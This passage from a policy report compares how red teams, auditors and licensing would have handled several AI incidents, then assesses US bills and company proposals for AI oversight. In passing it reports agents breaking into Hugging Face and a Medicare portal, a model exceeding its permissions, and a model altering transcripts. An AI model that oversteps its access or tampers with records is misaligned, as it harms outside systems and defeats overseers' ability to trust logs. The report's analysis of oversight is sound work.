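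Outsiders can't confirm much of this. We know of no published results showing how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions, how serious the violations were or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. Poor performance or high running costs could also have contributed to the decision. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders can't tell from the version number whether engineers had fixed the fault, trained a different model or changed the test.

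An outside red team with access in September could have repeated the tests and tried to find out what triggered the behaviour. OpenAI would still have decided what to do, and the outside team might have added little, because the finding was already bad enough to stop the launch. It would have been more useful on GPT-6.2 Astra, where it could have checked whether the behaviour was gone.

An auditor could have compared the test results with the release rule and the minutes of the decision, and asked whether OpenAI's staff were still using the model. A company can keep using a model internally after shelving its release, and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on sale either. An unreleased model that ignores its limits can do harm through any internal system it can reach, so in our view a few questions about its continued use are worth asking, even though auditors are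 scarce and there is a reasonable case for focusing them on models that reach the public.

A release licence would not have come into play, because OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone had to approve it. This case doesn't prove that licensing is unnecessary, because if OpenAI had released another model after equally bad results, outsiders might never have heard about them. An authority that received the test results for every model could compare those that were released with those that were held back.

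### The cases against the tools

The table gives our judgement of what each tool could have contributed.

| Case | Red team | Auditor | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Could have found the shared login in the spring, but perhaps not the unknown flaws | Could have found unclear rules for stopping a test, though a yearly visit would probably have missed the warnings | No role under a release licence; an internal-use licence could have kept tests suspended after 5 July |
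| Medicare portal | Could have staged refusals and seen an agent break in, if the behaviour was common enough | Could have questioned the silence after 12 August, with no reporting rule to enforce | Could have required a report 26 days sooner, as an ordinary reporting law could |
| Anthropic's policy | Nothing to test | Could have approved conduct under both versions, unless she had an outside standard | Could have refused the change if the pledge had been a licence condition |
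| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests found the fault | Could have confirmed the reason and checked whether staff still used the model | No role under a release licence; an internal-use licence could have covered continued use |

Some failures would get past all three tools, such as a rare action in a run that nobody has reason to reread. The Medicare break-in stayed in OpenAI's records for weeks, and a red team, an auditor or an official could not have acted on it until someone found it among billions of runs.

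Records that a model has altered are a worse problem, because the test, the audit and the licence application may all rely on the same logs and so repeat the same error. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI contained obvious tests of the technique. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler changes and found none, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently skilful forgery might not be visible in the transcript. Developers would need a second record on a system that the agents cannot reach.

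The tools also examine the developer and its models, but both break-ins depended partly on weaknesses elsewhere. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. The Australian portal let a visitor run commands on its server without a password. No AI auditor or licensing official would have inspected either system, and a criminal using an ordinary hacking tool could have exploited the same weaknesses.

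## Bills that join testing, auditing and approval

Red-teaming, auditing and licensing would each have left gaps in the OpenAI cases. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that combine them. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ on who should do the testing and on whether the government should define what is safe.

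### How the tools depend on one another

An authority that decides whether to approve a model needs a standard and evidence that the model meets it. Most of that evidence comes from testing. Developers run many of the tests and keep the records, so the authority also needs someone independent to check both.

Suppose a law lets Norrland, the invented developer, release N5 only if skilled attackers fail in at least 99 of every 100 attempts. Norrland reports that all 300 attacks on the public website version failed. An independent auditor repeats the attack on the version for business customers, where Norrland hasn't switched on the new filter, and succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts. The authority refuses to approve N5 until Norrland fixes this.

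Without the auditor, the authority would have approved N5 because of the 300 clean attempts. Without any testing, it would have had only Norrland's claim that the filter worked. If the law had set no standard, one official might have refused N5 after a single successful attack and another might have accepted it after fourteen. If nobody had had the power to refuse, Norrland could have read the auditor's report and launched N5 anyway. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) raised this last problem with the administration's plans in May, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

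Weakness in one part of the system limits what the others can achieve. To take invented figures, suppose testing detects a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, the finding reaches the authority undistorted 90 per cent of the time, and the authority then acts on it 90 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the system stops 65 per cent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If lenient auditors pass on only 30 per cent of findings undistorted, it stops 22 per cent, and even a perfect test would raise that only to 27 per cent. Congress therefore can't make up for poor auditing by paying for better tests.

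Testing may be the hardest part to improve by law, because Congress can't make a test's results predict how a model will behave in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary for more reasons when researchers test whole systems or groups of agents.

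### Three bills in early December

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In October he had said he distrusted voluntary promises because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft, which is circulated for comment before sponsors introduce the bill.

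The FRONTIER Act is older. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had published a section-by-section summary of the new version but not its full text. The details marked "July" in the table come from the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or from commentary on it, so Trahan may have changed them. A dash means that neither Hashim and colleagues nor the announcement by Jacobs's office gives that detail.

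| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models; threshold — | Frontier models; threshold — | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations (July) |
| Moment of testing | Before release | Before internal use and before release | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months (July) |
| Who tests | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
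| Standard | — | Binding standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to stop | A model needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | Government can block dangerous models |
| Appeal | — | "Due process" promised; procedure — | Administrative review and limited court review (July) |
| Penalties | — | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July) |
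| Funding | — | — | Developers' fees cover the cost of registration (July) |
| Start | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Frameworks and audits after one year; IVOs later (July) |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

### Government evaluators or private verifiers

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have no audit fee to lose, which removes the conflict of interest that worries critics of private auditors. They would still be open to political pressure, already a concern at CAISI, and could grow friendly with the staff they work beside.

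MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The best argument for this is in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. It says the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because adequate tests don't exist yet. A few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, do the best independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. If the law required large developers to use licensed verifiers, more money and talent would go into inventing better tests.

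There are two good replies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan for regulation, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat with a rival bill, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

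We think private verifiers are better suited to examining a company's management and records, while government staff are better suited to testing models for weapons-related abilities, because the relevant knowledge may be classified. None of the three bills divides the work quite this way.

A shortage of verifiers could also become a barrier. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* imagines a market with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for each appointment, which would have the effect of a ban that nobody had voted for. FRONTIER's July text limits this danger by requiring IVOs only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market's capacity and independence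 every year.

The July text contains several defences against a lenient verifier:

- An IVO must send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it.
- The IVO must describe any limits that the developer placed on its access.
- A senior member of the IVO must sign the report and certify that it omits nothing important.
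- The regulator must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to have reduced catastrophic risk enough. The IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but the threat works only if somebody discovers the IVO's mistakes. An IVO that approves weak protection against a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe will probably never see that catastrophe happen, and could keep its licence for years. The developer also still chooses its IVO.

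Large developers too small to need an IVO would have an annual audit, as in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee could not depend on the findings.

### What would count as safe enough

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. Evaluators would then have a fixed requirement to test against, and developers would know what to prepare for.

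FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, but the July text requires an IVO to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The IVO must consider how likely and how large both the benefits and the risk are. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO idea, praised the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law.

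An IVO could seldom apply this standard precisely. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A very profitable model could also pass while exposing the public to a large risk.

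The July bill also orders the regulator to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, model weight security and incident response. But a company could describe its thresholds fully and still set them too high.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that called California's SB 53 inadequate as a federal model, wants Congress to set minimum standards. With a minimum, a developer could not satisfy the law by following a weak framework, and Anthropic could not have lowered the standard by rewriting its own policy. Choosing the minimum is difficult because the science is so uncertain. A standard for protecting model weights would be feasible now, but compliance with a general limit on a model's tendency to deceive people would be hard to measure. The SAFE AI Act leaves these choices to officials, who can update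 a standard faster than Congress can amend a law but will face more pressure from companies while they write it.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly a model's capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop it. CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight as well, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can check them against records of computing use. To enforce a limit on capability, officials would need tests that the best models don't outgrow as quickly as they outgrew UK AISI's Zero Energy.

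### When the government could stop a model

MONITOR would create a true licence because developers would have to wait for approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could improve on that approach by requiring published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have developers give the NSA access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Because the release can go ahead when the authority does nothing, the bill is closer to the American drug law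 of 1938 than to a licence. It protects developers from endless waiting, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

The July version of FRONTIER let officials restrict a model only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Fathom wanted them to be able to act earlier. For example, an IVO might report that a developer's test environment is insecure, and the developer might do nothing. If the danger weren't yet imminent, officials couldn't restrict the model, and an emergency order issued after an agent escaped could come too late. It isn't clear whether the revised bill solves this problem.

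The SAFE AI Act would be more relevant than a release licence to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because it also covers internal use. But that break-in happened during a test, so even a check before internal use might have come too late. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which might have helped Hugging Face recover its losses. That liability would give developers a reason to contain their tests even without inspections by the regulator.

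Unlike SB 53, FRONTIER's July text counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

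Most of these powers would take effect long after enactment. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, when newer models would probably have overtaken those at the frontier in March 2027. FRONTIER's July text gives the regulator 180 days to write rules for IVOs, and the largest developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the first licensed IVO was ready to take clients. If licensing began on the last permitted day, this requirement would also start about 18 months after enactment, and any delay in licensing would postpone it further.

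### The dispute over state law

In the clearest change to FRONTIER since July, Trahan's revision sets a federal minimum that would override weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in force. Section 9(b) of the original would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

Obernolte is not formally sponsoring the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill had more Republican support. *Congress moves at tech pace* reported that four other representatives from both parties had joined them in introducing it.

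Technology companies have pressed for a single national rule. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. Even if that figure is wrong, companies that have to file similar reports in several states under different deadlines face extra costs, which uniform rules would reduce. But weak uniform rules could prevent Illinois from starting its audits in 2028, before any federal audit had replaced them. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, so none offers the industry the single rulebook it wants in return for accepting federal oversight.

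### The Senate draft and the companies' proposals

Republican Senate leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill in September. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also names Republican Ted Cruz as an author and says the bill concerns catastrophic risks. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote in October that the bill appeared far from a deal. We know of no published text, so we can't compare its provisions with those of the other bills.

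OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 proposes private assessments, a stronger CAISI and liability for severe harm with no general exemption for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability would give the other duties consequences, but that OpenAI states it as a single principle without working out how it would apply. Supporting a vague principle commits a company to little, because the details determine what it will have to pay.

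OpenAI also supports compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its lobbyists were backing parts of FRONTIER in September, when the bill still overrode state law and let developers choose their IVOs. Both features suited OpenAI, though that doesn't make the audits worthless. Few companies volunteer for outside inspection.

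Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June and later turned it into a draft bill, which became public in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft would require testing, public reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

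The draft makes it hard to suspend a model. The government could suspend one only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other agency could suspend a model.

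Anthropic's experience may have influenced these clauses. In June the government sent the company a letter that forced it to switch off two models but gave no specific details of the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that the reported jailbreak threatened a catastrophe, which would have been difficult if other public models could do the same things. The draft would also override some state laws. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if this draft counts as strong.

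In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the draft weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information. He said that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. We think the court order is a reasonable safeguard against abuse but that the threshold is too high, because a judge could review a well-defined lesser danger just as easily.

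On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to that of employees. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic says it already does many of these things, so the law would probably be less of a burden for it than for competitors that don't. Representative Greg Casar objected that slowing development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

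### Whether CAISI could do the work

The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's proposed pre-release check would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. The same limit applies to the bills, whether they use CAISI or a new office built around it.

Rep. Trahan's office (2026) put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million in June. The Great American AI Act, the draft that FRONTIER grew out of, would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than normal government salaries. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the authorisation covered fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and would have given CAISI its first formal basis in law. Authorisation only permits funding, so Congress would still have had to provide the money each year.

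Suppose the government placed ten of the SAFE AI Act's evaluators in each of five companies, at $400,000 a year each, including salary, support and secure equipment. They would cost roughly $20 million a year, a third more than CAISI's whole budget. With $100 million, CAISI could afford them and still have $80 million for writing standards, running its own tests and handling appeals. Finding enough evaluators would be harder, since only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI at the start of 2026.

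MONITOR would need fewer government testers, but officials would still have to understand the IVOs' reports well enough to approve or refuse each model. If five developers each applied to release six models a year, officials would have to make 30 decisions. Dividing $15 million among those decisions gives $500,000 each, about the price of an AAL-1 audit, and leaves nothing for licensing the IVOs or defending decisions in court.

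FRONTIER looks cheapest for the government because private bodies do the assessments and the regulator doesn't have to approve every release. But the regulator would still have to write the rules, license the IVOs and review every incident report from a developer. Five of the largest developers would also produce at least 10 IVO reports, 5 compliance audits and normally 20 summaries of internal risks every year. A small team could read the documents, but detecting an IVO's mistakes would take people who can repeat its tests. New York City's hiring-audit regulator, for example, read audits and still missed most of the problems.

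On this evidence, CAISI could not properly carry out the main duties in any of the three bills with $15 million a year. A budget of $100 million would be a plausible start for FRONTIER or MONITOR, and perhaps for a small version of the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, but it would not by itself protect CAISI's independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and sustained funding, because specialists are unlikely to leave well-paid jobs for an office that might lose its funding a year later.

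### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

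Even with these majorities, Democrats would need Republican help to pass a bill. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", although the White House Accord he signed leaves room for later legislation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans, but describes the effort as difficult.

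The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Democrats have not agreed on one plan. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their committees.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Some Democrats fear that Republicans will use their last weeks in control to pass a weaker bill that overrides state laws. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in those weeks.
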